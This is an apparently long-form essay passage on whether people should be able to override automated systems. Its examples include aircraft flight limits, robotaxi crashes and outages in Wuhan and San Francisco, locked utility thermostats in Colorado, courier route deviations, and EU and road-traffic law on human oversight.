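That second approach is hardly available for robotaxis. Airlines train their pilots for years and doctors examine them regularly, yet one still killed 149 other people. A robotaxi with a working steering wheel would give the same kind of control, though over a much smaller vehicle, to anyone who could book a ride, including people who booked because they were too drunk to drive.

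### Limits that pilots can and can't exceed

Aircraft makers disagree about whether a computer should be able to block a pilot's command. On the Airbus A320 and its successors, the computers normally enforce fixed limits. The aircraft won't bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), however hard the pilot moves the controls. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can go past it.

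Supporters of Boeing's approach point to China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The pilots recovered by pulling out at around 5 g, far beyond what the designers had allowed for, and damaged the tail. Everyone survived. It isn't certain that they needed to pull so hard, but a computer that held them to 2.5 g might have left them too little height to recover.

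Supporters of fixed limits reply that pilots in an emergency shouldn't have to worry about breaking the aircraft. When an A320 lost power in both engines over New York in 2009, the limits let its captain pull the stick fully back without risk of stalling before he landed on the Hudson River. The National Transportation Safety Board confirmed this, although it found that the software had reduced the aircraft's response to his last pull.

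A fixed limit depends on accurate data. On Qantas flight 72, in 2008, a faulty unit sent false readings to the flight computers of an Airbus A330, and they twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than 100 people were injured, some seriously. On Air France 447, the computers detected that their data was unreliable and switched off the stall protection, leaving the pilots without it when they needed it.

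The choice therefore depends on whether the sensors or the pilots are more likely to be wrong when they disagree. Accident records haven't settled this, because such disagreements are rare and the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways. MCAS doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute, because Boeing, known for giving pilots final authority, built a function that could keep acting after pilots countered it.

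Whether a car should be able to refuse a command depends on the command. A car would seldom be wrong to refuse to drive into a wall, which its sensors can detect, but it would often be wrong to refuse to leave its route, because sensors can't detect the rider's reasons for wanting to leave it.

### Who gets the blame

An override also affects how people judge a crash. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave participants short invented stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

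In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup about equally whether it was a human or a machine. A rider who used an override and killed someone could therefore expect about as much blame as a machine that made the same mistake.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. Participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study. The presence of a human also reduced the blame placed on the machine. As main driver, the machine received a blame score of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it behaved identically in both cases. In the second study, a fully driverless car scored about 76, compared with 60 for a machine with a human backup.

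Participants had rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in a third study, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and colleagues believe the results apply beyond invented stories and cite the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. One crash is weak support, but if jurors react as the participants did, they may be too lenient towards companies whose cars leave a human in the loop. Awad and colleagues suggest that national safety rules may be needed to compensate.

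The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. She absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The board blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

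Vasquez was at fault because her job was to watch the road. A passenger has no such job, but other people might expect a passenger with a stop button to watch the road too. In Awad and colleagues' stories about fully driverless cars, participants put some of the blame on the human, even though the human could do nothing. They would probably have asked why nobody pressed the stop button if the cars had had one.

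A person who can intervene should be held responsible only if she has a fair chance to do so. She needs to know that something is wrong, know what the control does, and have time to act. A rider who has been told about the stop button and sees a flooded road from 200 metres away meets these conditions, but one who looks up from a book a second before a crash does not. Lawmakers could offer the button and still state that passengers have no duty to watch the road, so that riders wouldn't have to accept the blame to get the control.

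### Control without a hand on the wheel

If holding the wheel can make people responsible without giving them real control, perhaps control should be defined differently. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch roads authority, Santoni de Sio (2016) borrowed the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons. He argued that people should always keep such control over automated vehicles, but that it needn't be direct. A well-designed partly automated car could provide it, as could a vehicle with a remote supervisor. He thought meaningful human control was also possible in principle with full automation, but difficult to achieve with the technology and laws of the time.

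In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

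Uber's test car shows why a human in the driver's seat isn't enough. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the car failed to respond to a clear reason to brake. The pilots of Lion Air 610 were at the controls but couldn't understand a function they had never heard of. By contrast, a robotaxi with no steering wheel could meet both conditions if it reliably avoided pedestrians and its makers understood its limits and took responsibility for them.

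This is a better test of safety than asking who holds the wheel, but it is an incomplete test of freedom because it doesn't specify whose reasons the car must respond to. A robotaxi could give its operator and a city meaningful control by responding faithfully to the operator's wish to save energy and the city's wish to reduce congestion, while giving its rider no say in the route.

Engineers already write structured arguments, called assurance cases, to show that an aircraft or an oil platform is acceptably safe. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to ethics, using an imaginary robotaxi service as its example. A system passes only if nobody it affects could reasonably object to its use. One of the proposal's goals is respect for people's capacity to act on their own reasons, and any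 limits on that capacity must be shared fairly.

An operator would then have to explain in writing why riders can't choose their streets, and the riders could dispute the explanation. Porter and colleagues offer a framework for deliberation and don't claim that it settles disputes. A rider and an operator could fill in the same template and still disagree about whether the rider could reasonably object to a two-minute detour past a shop.

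### From the driver to the technical supervisor

Road-traffic law started from the assumption that somebody is driving. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Under an amendment that came into force in March 2016, systems that influence how a vehicle is driven are compatible with this duty if they either meet international technical regulations or can be overridden or switched off by the driver.

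The amendment made an override an alternative to meeting the technical regulations, though people sometimes describe it as a general rule that automated systems must have one. Another amendment, in force since July 2022, lets a country treat the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its laws on operating such vehicles. This amendment doesn't mention overriding, and it applies only within that country's territory. The United States isn't a party to the convention, so none of this binds Waymo in California.

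Germany shows the change most clearly. Its 2017 law allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while the car drove itself, but they had to stay ready to take over, and the system had to let them override or deactivate it at any time. A 2021 law allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas and gave the power to deactivate them to a "technical supervisor", who can be somewhere else.

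The supervisor doesn't drive. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it makes a safe stop and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve. The supervisor can switch the system off, must do so when the car signals that this is necessary, and must contact the passengers after a safe stop. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people, much as an Airbus can refuse a pilot's instructions.

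The person with the legal power to deactivate the car therefore no longer sits in it. That makes sense for safety, since a trained supervisor should make fewer mistakes than a frightened passenger. But the supervisor may know less about what is happening inside the car, and works for or under an owner whose interests may differ from the passenger's.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also distinguishes between journeys with and without a "user-in-charge". A user-in-charge sits where she could drive and must take over when the car signals her to, after enough warning. While the car drives itself, she generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. If she doesn't respond to the signal, she becomes responsible again when the warning period ends, but the car must still be able to deal safely with her failure to respond. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator will oversee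 the vehicle, and everyone inside will be a passenger. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

The British approach deals with part of the blame problem by protecting people from prosecution for driving they didn't do, but it can't stop newspapers or neighbours from asking why they didn't take the wheel.

The United Nations writes the technical rules that many countries apply to new cars. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but still need a driver ready to take over. A driver who steers firmly enough overrides the system. If she doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, within the 5 to 15 seconds that researchers have recommended. But the system may weaken or suppress a driver's action that would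 cause an imminent collision. The regulation therefore follows Boeing's approach for ordinary driving and permits something like Airbus's when a crash is imminent.

A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, including those in driverless cars, was due for a vote in June 2026. Manufacturers would have to present a documented argument that their system is safe, let auditors examine how they manage safety, and monitor their cars on the road. UN vehicle regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one couldn't bind manufacturers before the end of the year.

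Lawmakers also have to decide whether drivers may override speed limiters and devices that stop drunk people from driving. For driverless vehicles, the German, British and UN rules cover who may stop the car, approve a manoeuvre or take the wheel, but they don't give robotaxi passengers a right to choose which street the car takes.

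## Overrides in home heating, power grids and delivery work

The question of whether people or machines should have the last word came up in homes and workplaces well before robotaxis carried paying passengers. In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) imagined a future where everyday objects contain small connected computers that act by themselves, and asked how people could stay in control of them. Among other things, they proposed a general "right for the last word".

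*Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces* (Kinder, Ball and Busby, 2007) quotes a passage that uses the term "technology paternalism" for cases where machines act by themselves, without control, and their owners can't overrule them. The quoted writers also give the example of a car that beeps when its driver hasn't fastened her seat belt, according to *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (Nova, 2008). That is a mild case, because she can put up with the noise and drive on. A car that wouldn't start would fit the definition better.

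Others have since used the term more loosely. In 2024, the German BigBrotherAwards, which shame organisations for violating people's privacy, gave a prize to technology paternalism as a general trend. In the award speech, *Technology Paternalism*, Tangens (2024) complains about a kettle that beeps whenever someone lifts it and has no setting to silence it. The beeping disturbs the kettle's owner but doesn't take a decision away from her, since she can still make tea. Tangens worries more about technology so convenient that people stop noticing what it decides for them.

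### Who gets the last word?

Spiekermann and Pallas allow exceptions to their rule. According to Kinder and colleagues, the two think a machine may restrict what someone does only if the action harms others, as pollution does. A worker who drills without safety glasses risks only her own eyes, so on this view the drill should still work.

Kinder and colleagues, who studied a British road maintenance company for two years, doubt that the line is so clear. If a worker loses an eye, the employer may face a lawsuit, and it may have promised a client that everyone on site would follow the safety rules. They also object that the exception doesn't settle the matter, because somebody still has to decide what is good for the general public.

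Another difficulty is that almost everything people do burdens others in some way. The ring-road rider who overrode her car delayed each driver on the bridge by 3.6 seconds. If any burden on others were enough to deny an override, people could almost never override the machine, so the right to the last word needs a threshold. Spiekermann and Pallas sensibly ask designers to consider exceptions "very carefully", but that doesn't settle how much harm justifies one.

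The definition also refers to owners. A robotaxi rider doesn't own the car, and a courier may not own the device that lists her stops. Read literally, the definition would give final control to the taxi company or the courier's employer. It would have to cover users too in order to protect the people who most need it.

Nova also quotes a worry that Spiekermann and Pallas raise themselves. The computer scientist Mark Weiser wanted computers to become "calm", working in the background without demanding attention, but people can't control something without paying attention to it. Someone who had to approve every action of her boiler and fridge would have little time for anything else. The right to the last word is more attractive if it lets her step in when something goes wrong.

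Spiekermann later surveyed about 4,000 people, as described in *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*. Their sense of control affected how they felt about a technology, and those feelings strongly affected whether they intended to use or buy it. She also worked on a way for shoppers to control the radio tags that shops attach to goods. Each tag would be locked when it left the shop, and the shopper would decide when a device could read it. More than 60% of over 500 participants preferred to disconnect the tags for good by having them destroyed at the exit, because they found the finer control too complicated.

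### How a utility turns down the air conditioning

On very hot afternoons, air conditioners can push demand for electricity close to what power plants can supply. If demand exceeds supply, the utility may have to cut power to whole districts. A gentler method is to have thousands of homes use slightly less electricity for a few hours.

A customer enrols, usually in return for a payment, and links her connected thermostat to the programme. When the utility expects a shortage, it sends a signal over the internet, often through the thermostat maker's servers. Each thermostat then raises its target temperature by a few degrees. The air conditioner stays off while the house slowly warms to the new target, then runs less than usual. Some programmes cool the house beforehand to delay the discomfort. Afterwards, the thermostat returns to its earlier setting. With electric heating in winter, the utility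 lowers the target instead.

In many programmes, a customer who feels too hot can override the signal by turning the temperature back down.

The effect of overrides on a utility depends on their timing as well as their number. Suppose 20,000 homes each use 1 kilowatt less for four hours, reducing demand by 20 megawatts. If a fifth of them override halfway through, the utility loses only 10% of the planned energy savings. But the reduction falls to 16 megawatts for the last two hours, so if the shortage is worst at the end, the utility loses a fifth of the reduction when it most needs it. The loss may be larger for a while, because an air conditioner runs at full power when it has to cool a hot house.

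The utility could compensate by enrolling 25,000 homes instead of 20,000. If it paid each new customer $125 in the first year, the extra 5,000 would cost $625,000. In this invented example, removing the override would be worth roughly that much to the utility, ignoring recruitment costs and customer anger.

### The locked thermostats in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, thousands of Xcel Energy customers in Colorado tried to turn down their thermostats and couldn't. High temperatures and the loss of a power plant had caused an electricity shortage, according to KNSI's *22000 colorado xcel energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022). Xcel confirmed that it had locked 22,000 customers out for hours. Some said their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

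The customers had all joined a programme called AC Rewards, which paid $100 on enrolment and $25 a year. In return, KNSI reports, they allowed Xcel to control the temperature of their homes during an emergency. Xcel responded to the complaints by saying that the programme was voluntary and that customers "chose to be part of" it, according to Fox Business' *Colorado utility company locks 22,000 thermostats in 90 degree weather*.

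But many customers had probably come to expect an override. A customer named Talarico told Denver7 that he could normally override such messages, according to *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. This time his thermostat stayed at 78 or 79°F in the hottest part of the day. According to WPXI, this was the first lockout in the programme's six years. WPXI also puts the programme's total membership at 22,000, whereas KNSI puts it at about 45,600. If KNSI is right, the lockout affected about half of the members.

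Xcel has a good defence of the lock by Spiekermann and Pallas's standard, which makes an exception for harm to others. Extra cooling during a shortage can help cause a blackout, which would also affect people who never joined the programme. The lock was also hardly paternalistic in the ordinary sense, since Xcel wasn't claiming that a warm house was good for the people inside.

The customers' consent is the weaker part of the defence. Ulysses knew about the ropes when he told his crew to tighten them, whereas the Colorado customers had accepted a condition that Xcel didn't use for six years, while everything they saw on their thermostats suggested that they could always refuse an adjustment. If the payments never changed, someone who joined at the start would have received about $250 in return for one very uncomfortable afternoon. Many people might accept those terms again, but they should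 understand them first.

The lock also applied regardless of who was at home. A healthy adult can tolerate 88°F for a few hours, but the same heat could be dangerous for an older person with heart disease. The utility could have ended the lock automatically in any house that became too hot, and let people with medical conditions opt out during emergencies. If one home in twenty had opted out, and those homes were typical, the utility would have lost about 5% of the reduction. It could also have offered a second contract with a smaller payment for customers who wanted to keep the override.

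### Adjusting a forecast by two points

People may refuse to use a machine they can't override, which is a reason to offer an override even if they use it badly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this with forecasts. Earlier research had found that people often rejected an algorithm once they knew it made mistakes, even when its mistakes were smaller than their own.

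In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate the student's percentile in a standardised maths test, which is the percentage of test-takers who scored lower. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Before starting, most of them had to choose between their own estimates and those of a statistical model, which they were told was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

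Some participants could not change the model's estimates at all. Others could change each one by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of the 20 estimates with their own. A second experiment, with 816 online participants, tested how small the permitted change could be.

| Power to change the model's estimates | Chose the model, experiment 1 | Chose the model, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
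| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Change each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Change each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People who could change the model's estimates were also more accurate on average and earned more. Dietvorst and colleagues found that this was because more of them used the model. Skillful changes don't explain the difference. If someone can move each estimate by only 2 percentiles and always moves it in the right direction, an average error of 17.5 percentiles falls to 15.5 at best. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people's adjustments often made forecasts worse.

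Participants changed the estimates by less than they were allowed to. Those who could change each estimate by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved it by 1.33. In a third experiment, 818 participants made ten forecasts using one method and saw how well they had done before choosing a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model, and were more likely to choose it again.

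The researchers repeated the main result with a different forecasting task. They also tested another kind of limit and again found that its size hardly mattered. But people don't always dislike algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. In earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people also chose the algorithm if they hadn't yet seen how it performed. An override may therefore be most useful for people who have already seen a machine go wrong, such as a rider whose last robotaxi got stuck behind a lorry.

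These experiments involved small sums and strangers' test scores, and participants who disliked the model could use their own estimates instead. A customer locked out of her thermostat has no such alternative during the lockout, although she can leave the programme afterwards. The results therefore give a utility or a taxi company a commercial reason to offer some control, at least while its customers can go elsewhere.

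### When couriers change the order of their stops

Delivery companies often give drivers a computer-planned route but let them depart from it. When a large soft drinks company did this in Mexico and the United States, three out of four deliveries over one year didn't follow the planned sequence, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*. The article also describes survey-based research suggesting that drivers like to repeat familiar routes and rely heavily on experience.

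Analysing the same company, Li and Phillips predicted from the circumstances whether a driver would deviate, with 71% accuracy in Mexico and 84% in the United States. Drivers with more customers to visit were more likely to deviate and to make the route longer by doing so. The customers' postcodes also helped to predict deviations, so drivers may have been responding to something about particular neighbourhoods, though that doesn't prove they were right.

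*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025), a study of 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai, is less favorable to couriers. It uses six months of records from Cainiao, a large Chinese delivery company. The researchers didn't know what route advice the couriers had received, so they used machine learning to predict travel times and computed the quickest order of stops themselves. The study therefore measures how far couriers departed from this route, which the couriers may never have seen.

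Finding the quickest order is difficult because the number of possible orders grows so fast as stops are added. Ten stops can be visited in 3,628,800 orders. A simple approach is to always go to the nearest remaining stop, but this can be wasteful. Suppose a courier has one delivery 1.5 km to the west and two to the east, at 1 km and 3 km. If she follows this approach, she does both eastern deliveries and then comes back for the western one, travelling 7.5 km. Going west first would take only 6 km.

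The Shanghai couriers often behaved like the first courier. They were more likely to choose the computed next stop than any other single option, but distance influenced them more than either the computed choice or travel time. They preferred nearby stops more strongly during rush hour and when many parcels remained. The researchers predicted that the couriers' routes took 91% longer than the computed ones on average, with a median of 54%. The extra time was greater for inexperienced couriers and on longer routes.

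Actual travel times also exceeded predictions by 98% on average. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that couriers didn't know more about traffic than the algorithm could predict. Alternatively, the predictions may have been too optimistic. A model might leave out the time needed to find a parking space or a working lift, which would make the computed route look better than it is.

Results from other workplaces are similarly mixed. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe research on car merchants who ignored recommended prices and made less profit, and on radiologists who put quick tasks first and became less productive. However, the more experienced radiologists deviated more often and were nonetheless more productive than their colleagues. People who refilled vending machines often ignored advice on what to stock, and their performance did not suffer.

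In a warehouse study by Sun and colleagues (2022), workers rejected the box size an algorithm recommended either because the goods didn't fit, which left them no choice, or because the goods did fit but would have taken more effort to pack. A company that only counted overrides would treat both as disobedience.

### Local knowledge and the feeling of control

An override can improve the outcome when the person has information the machine lacks. A courier may avoid a street outside a school at half past eight, or visit an office when somebody is there to sign for the parcel. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite research from 2019 in which drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster. They also report that Amazon and DHL are trying to build couriers' behaviour into their route planning. If ten drivers avoid the same street every morning, the planner can learn to avoid it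 too, which can help new drivers.

That works for patterns but not for one-off events. Nova imagines a connected fridge that alerts the emergency services because an elderly woman hasn't opened it for two weeks. She is staying with her grandson. Data about her past habits could not have revealed this, but she could have prevented the alarm by pressing one button.

Local knowledge doesn't guarantee a good decision, however. Kinder followed a two-man crew whose work order told them to repair potholes on a badly damaged road. No computer was involved, but the crew had the same problem as a courier with an unsuitable route. They could see that some holes were in the middle of the road and that they would need two more men to direct traffic. When they phoned the depot, the staff told them to repair the holes that needed patching, which didn't help. The crew first decided to leave the holes in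 the middle. Although they had recognised the danger that their managers had missed, they later filled those holes without cones while one man watched for cars.

At the other extreme, people still wanted the power to change a forecast by 2 percentiles, even though it adds almost no information. A company could exploit this by giving customers a control that does almost nothing. The participants in these experiments knew how little they could change, because they had to type out a sentence describing it exactly. A utility could be equally open and let customers move their thermostats by one degree during an emergency. It would keep most of the reduction in electricity use, and customers might resent the remaining adjustment less, though an experiment on maths scores can't establish that.

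A company can test whether an override adds knowledge or only a feeling of control by comparing results with and without it. If deliveries get faster when experienced couriers reorder their stops, the company should let them do it freely. If new couriers only lose time by reordering, it could show them how many minutes each change will add before they make it. An override that allows only small changes may be enough when people mainly want to feel involved, but it would be useless to a courier whose next stop is behind a locked gate.

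This comparison needs an agreed measure of success, such as a student's correct percentile or the hours a parcel company counts. If a passenger overrides the route planner to take the riverside street for the view, an experiment that measured only travel time would count her choice as a mistake, even though she wasn't trying to predict the fastest route. The same applies to a man who sets his thermostat lower because he is ill. He knows something about his own house that the utility doesn't, even if he knows nothing about the electricity grid.

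### The overseer's power under the EU AI Act

European law contains two different models of human control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, and avoid relying on it too much. She must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, or stop it safely with a button or similar control.

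The organisation that uses the system chooses this overseer, who must have the necessary competence, training and authority but doesn't have to be the person the system affects. Suppose a delivery company uses AI to assign work based on couriers' past behaviour, a use the Act classifies as high-risk. A manager must be able to reject an assignment, but Article 14 doesn't give the courier that power. Another article entitles affected people to an explanation of some decisions, though not to an override.

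Software that orders delivery stops by travel time alone might not count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity and heating, but a programme that adjusts home thermostats may not qualify. Even if it did, Article 14 would give the stop button to the utility's staff, who in a case like Colorado's would be the people who had locked the thermostats.

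Article 14 largely doesn't cover driverless cars either. The EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including employment and energy, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

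### The affected person's claim under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example.

A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if she has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, she can give her view, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene. She can't overrule the decision herself, and the human reviewer may uphold it.

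Overrides can matter a great deal to people who work through an app. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decisions and that its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. A newer EU directive on platform work goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

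Article 22 is much less useful for small decisions. A two-minute detour past a shop or the order of a courier's stops on an ordinary day would hardly count as significant, even if hundreds of such decisions added up to something serious. A company can also avoid the article by having a person make the decision on the machine's advice, as long as that person really considers the case and has the authority to change the result.

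A European customer whose thermostat was locked during a heatwave might have a better argument, particularly if the heat endangered her health. But she would need help within the hour, and the GDPR generally gives companies a month to respond to a request.

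## Disconnecting from the network, and who can command the car through it

A right to disconnect is worth much more with some machines than with others. A connected thermostat that loses the internet usually keeps controlling the air conditioning, and its owner can still set the temperature on the wall unit, but a robotaxi that loses its link may pull over and stay there.

### What the connection carries

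Most connected cars have a mobile modem with its own SIM card. Satellite navigation is separate, because the car only receives those signals, so a car without a modem can still work out where it is. Designs differ, but cutting the modem typically has these effects:

| Function | What the rider or owner loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Corrections when streets change | Driving on the stored map |
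| Traffic data | News of jams, crashes and closures | Route planning, using typical speeds |
| Remote assistance | Advice from staff when the car is stuck | Everything the car can resolve by itself |
| Software updates | Repairs and new functions | The installed version, faults included |
| Booking and payment | The next robotaxi ride | Perhaps the current ride, if the car can finish it alone |
| Emergency calls from the car | A quick line to help, with the car's location | The rider's own phone |
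| Remote stopping | Protection if a thief takes the car | The car's own brakes and safe stop |

People who want to disconnect usually object to remote stopping or to the data that leaves the car. If one modem carries everything, disconnecting it also removes the other functions. Engineers could provide some of those functions separately. For example, car radios have long received coded traffic reports over FM, which warn of jams without revealing the car's location or letting anyone send it commands.

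### Why a driverless car usually stops

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a car to stop safely if its radio link to the technical supervisor fails or if someone accesses that link without permission. If a passenger could disconnect the car, doing so would stop it and cut her off from the staff who might help her afterwards.

Driverless cars need a network link under other countries' rules too. California requires a link between the car and its remote staff, so that the staff can follow the car's status and talk to passengers. Switzerland has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes since March 2025, but an operator in a control centre must monitor them. A company that let riders cut the link during a trip would probably breach its permit.

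The law could be different, because a self-contained car like McBride's doesn't need a network to keep driving. A robotaxi with a good stored map might finish most of its trips alone. Suppose a fleet makes 20,000 trips a day and one in 50 needs remote assistance. If every rider disconnected, 19,600 trips would end normally and 400 would end with a stuck car and no remote help. An operator could reasonably allow riders to disconnect only on routes where its cars almost never need help.

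On the successful trips, the rider would have no more say over which streets the car took, but nobody could use the network to divert or follow her. That protection might matter to a journalist going to meet a source, but hardly to someone going to the supermarket.

Disconnecting gives much more control to someone whose car has a steering wheel, since she can drive it herself. It can also help a passenger who doesn't mind if the car stops because she can take a nearby tram instead. A passenger with neither a steering wheel nor another way to travel gains very little.

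### The Wuhan stoppage

At about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis stuck in the road (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. Police said more than 100 had halted because of a "system malfunction" (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*). Other reports give figures from about 80 to 200. Some of the cars had stopped on elevated ring roads, and other vehicles rear-ended several of them, but police reported no injuries.

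Accounts differ on whether the riders could get out. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, then opened the door and left. According to The Standard, a traffic police officer said that the doors could be opened but that some riders hesitated because of heavy traffic. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) claims that some riders "simply couldn't open the car doors", but it appeared on a website that collects curiosities and is weak evidence against the police account.

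Being able to open the door did not help every passenger, though. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a man named Lu who spent nearly two hours in a car on an elevated road while lorries sped past on both sides. The SOS button did not connect him to anyone, and his calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting off. The car eventually drove itself to the edge of the road, but he still didn't dare get out because he didn't know where he could walk. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 p.m. Another passenger, Zhou, said she had received a warning from her car not to open the door because it had a fault. A passing traffic officer helped her get away, but she still had to pay the fare.

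Nobody has publicly established the cause. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says a preliminary inquiry found that Baidu engineers, acting without authorisation, had ordered the moving cars to stop on the spot so they could collect data. Carscoops (2026) attributes the claim about the order to an unnamed source.

A Chinese commentary published in July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), instead says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a safe stop, but it doesn't explain the basis for this claim. Customer service staff had also told riders that there was a network fault. A city transport official promised in April to publish the findings. By 5 September, Baidu still hadn't disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

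If the cars stopped because they lost the link, a disconnect button would have caused the same failure. If engineers sent a stop command, a rider who had already disconnected would have avoided it, as long as her car could drive without the link. In either case, pressing the button after the car had stopped would not have helped.

China reportedly stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles after the incident, although Reuters couldn't verify this (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that authorisation was back in force by 23 July. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in early August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). In one of them, some users could order a car but waited a long time without getting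 one, FintecDaily reports.

In June, drafters finished a mandatory Chinese safety standard that would require cars to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with their own systems. Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện* says the standard is due to take effect in July 2027. The car's strategy would have to be "reasonable", which could still mean stopping. But Lu would have avoided most of the danger if the car had been able to reach the hard shoulder without help.

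### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights at major junctions and at one point affected 130,000 electricity customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars froze mid-ride and blocked traffic.

Waymo attributes this to a backlog of requests to its staff. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a junction where every driver stops and takes turns, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a sudden rise in these requests caused the backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it ran far fewer cars, Autonomous Vehicle International reports.

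A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute and usually receive 60. During a blackout they receive 150, so the queue grows by 50 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are in the queue, and the last one will wait five minutes at its junction. If requests then fall back to 60 a minute, staff need another twelve and a half minutes to clear the queue. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block other cars, which may then need help too.

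Waymo eventually ordered its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service resumed on Sunday evening. Waymo also began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

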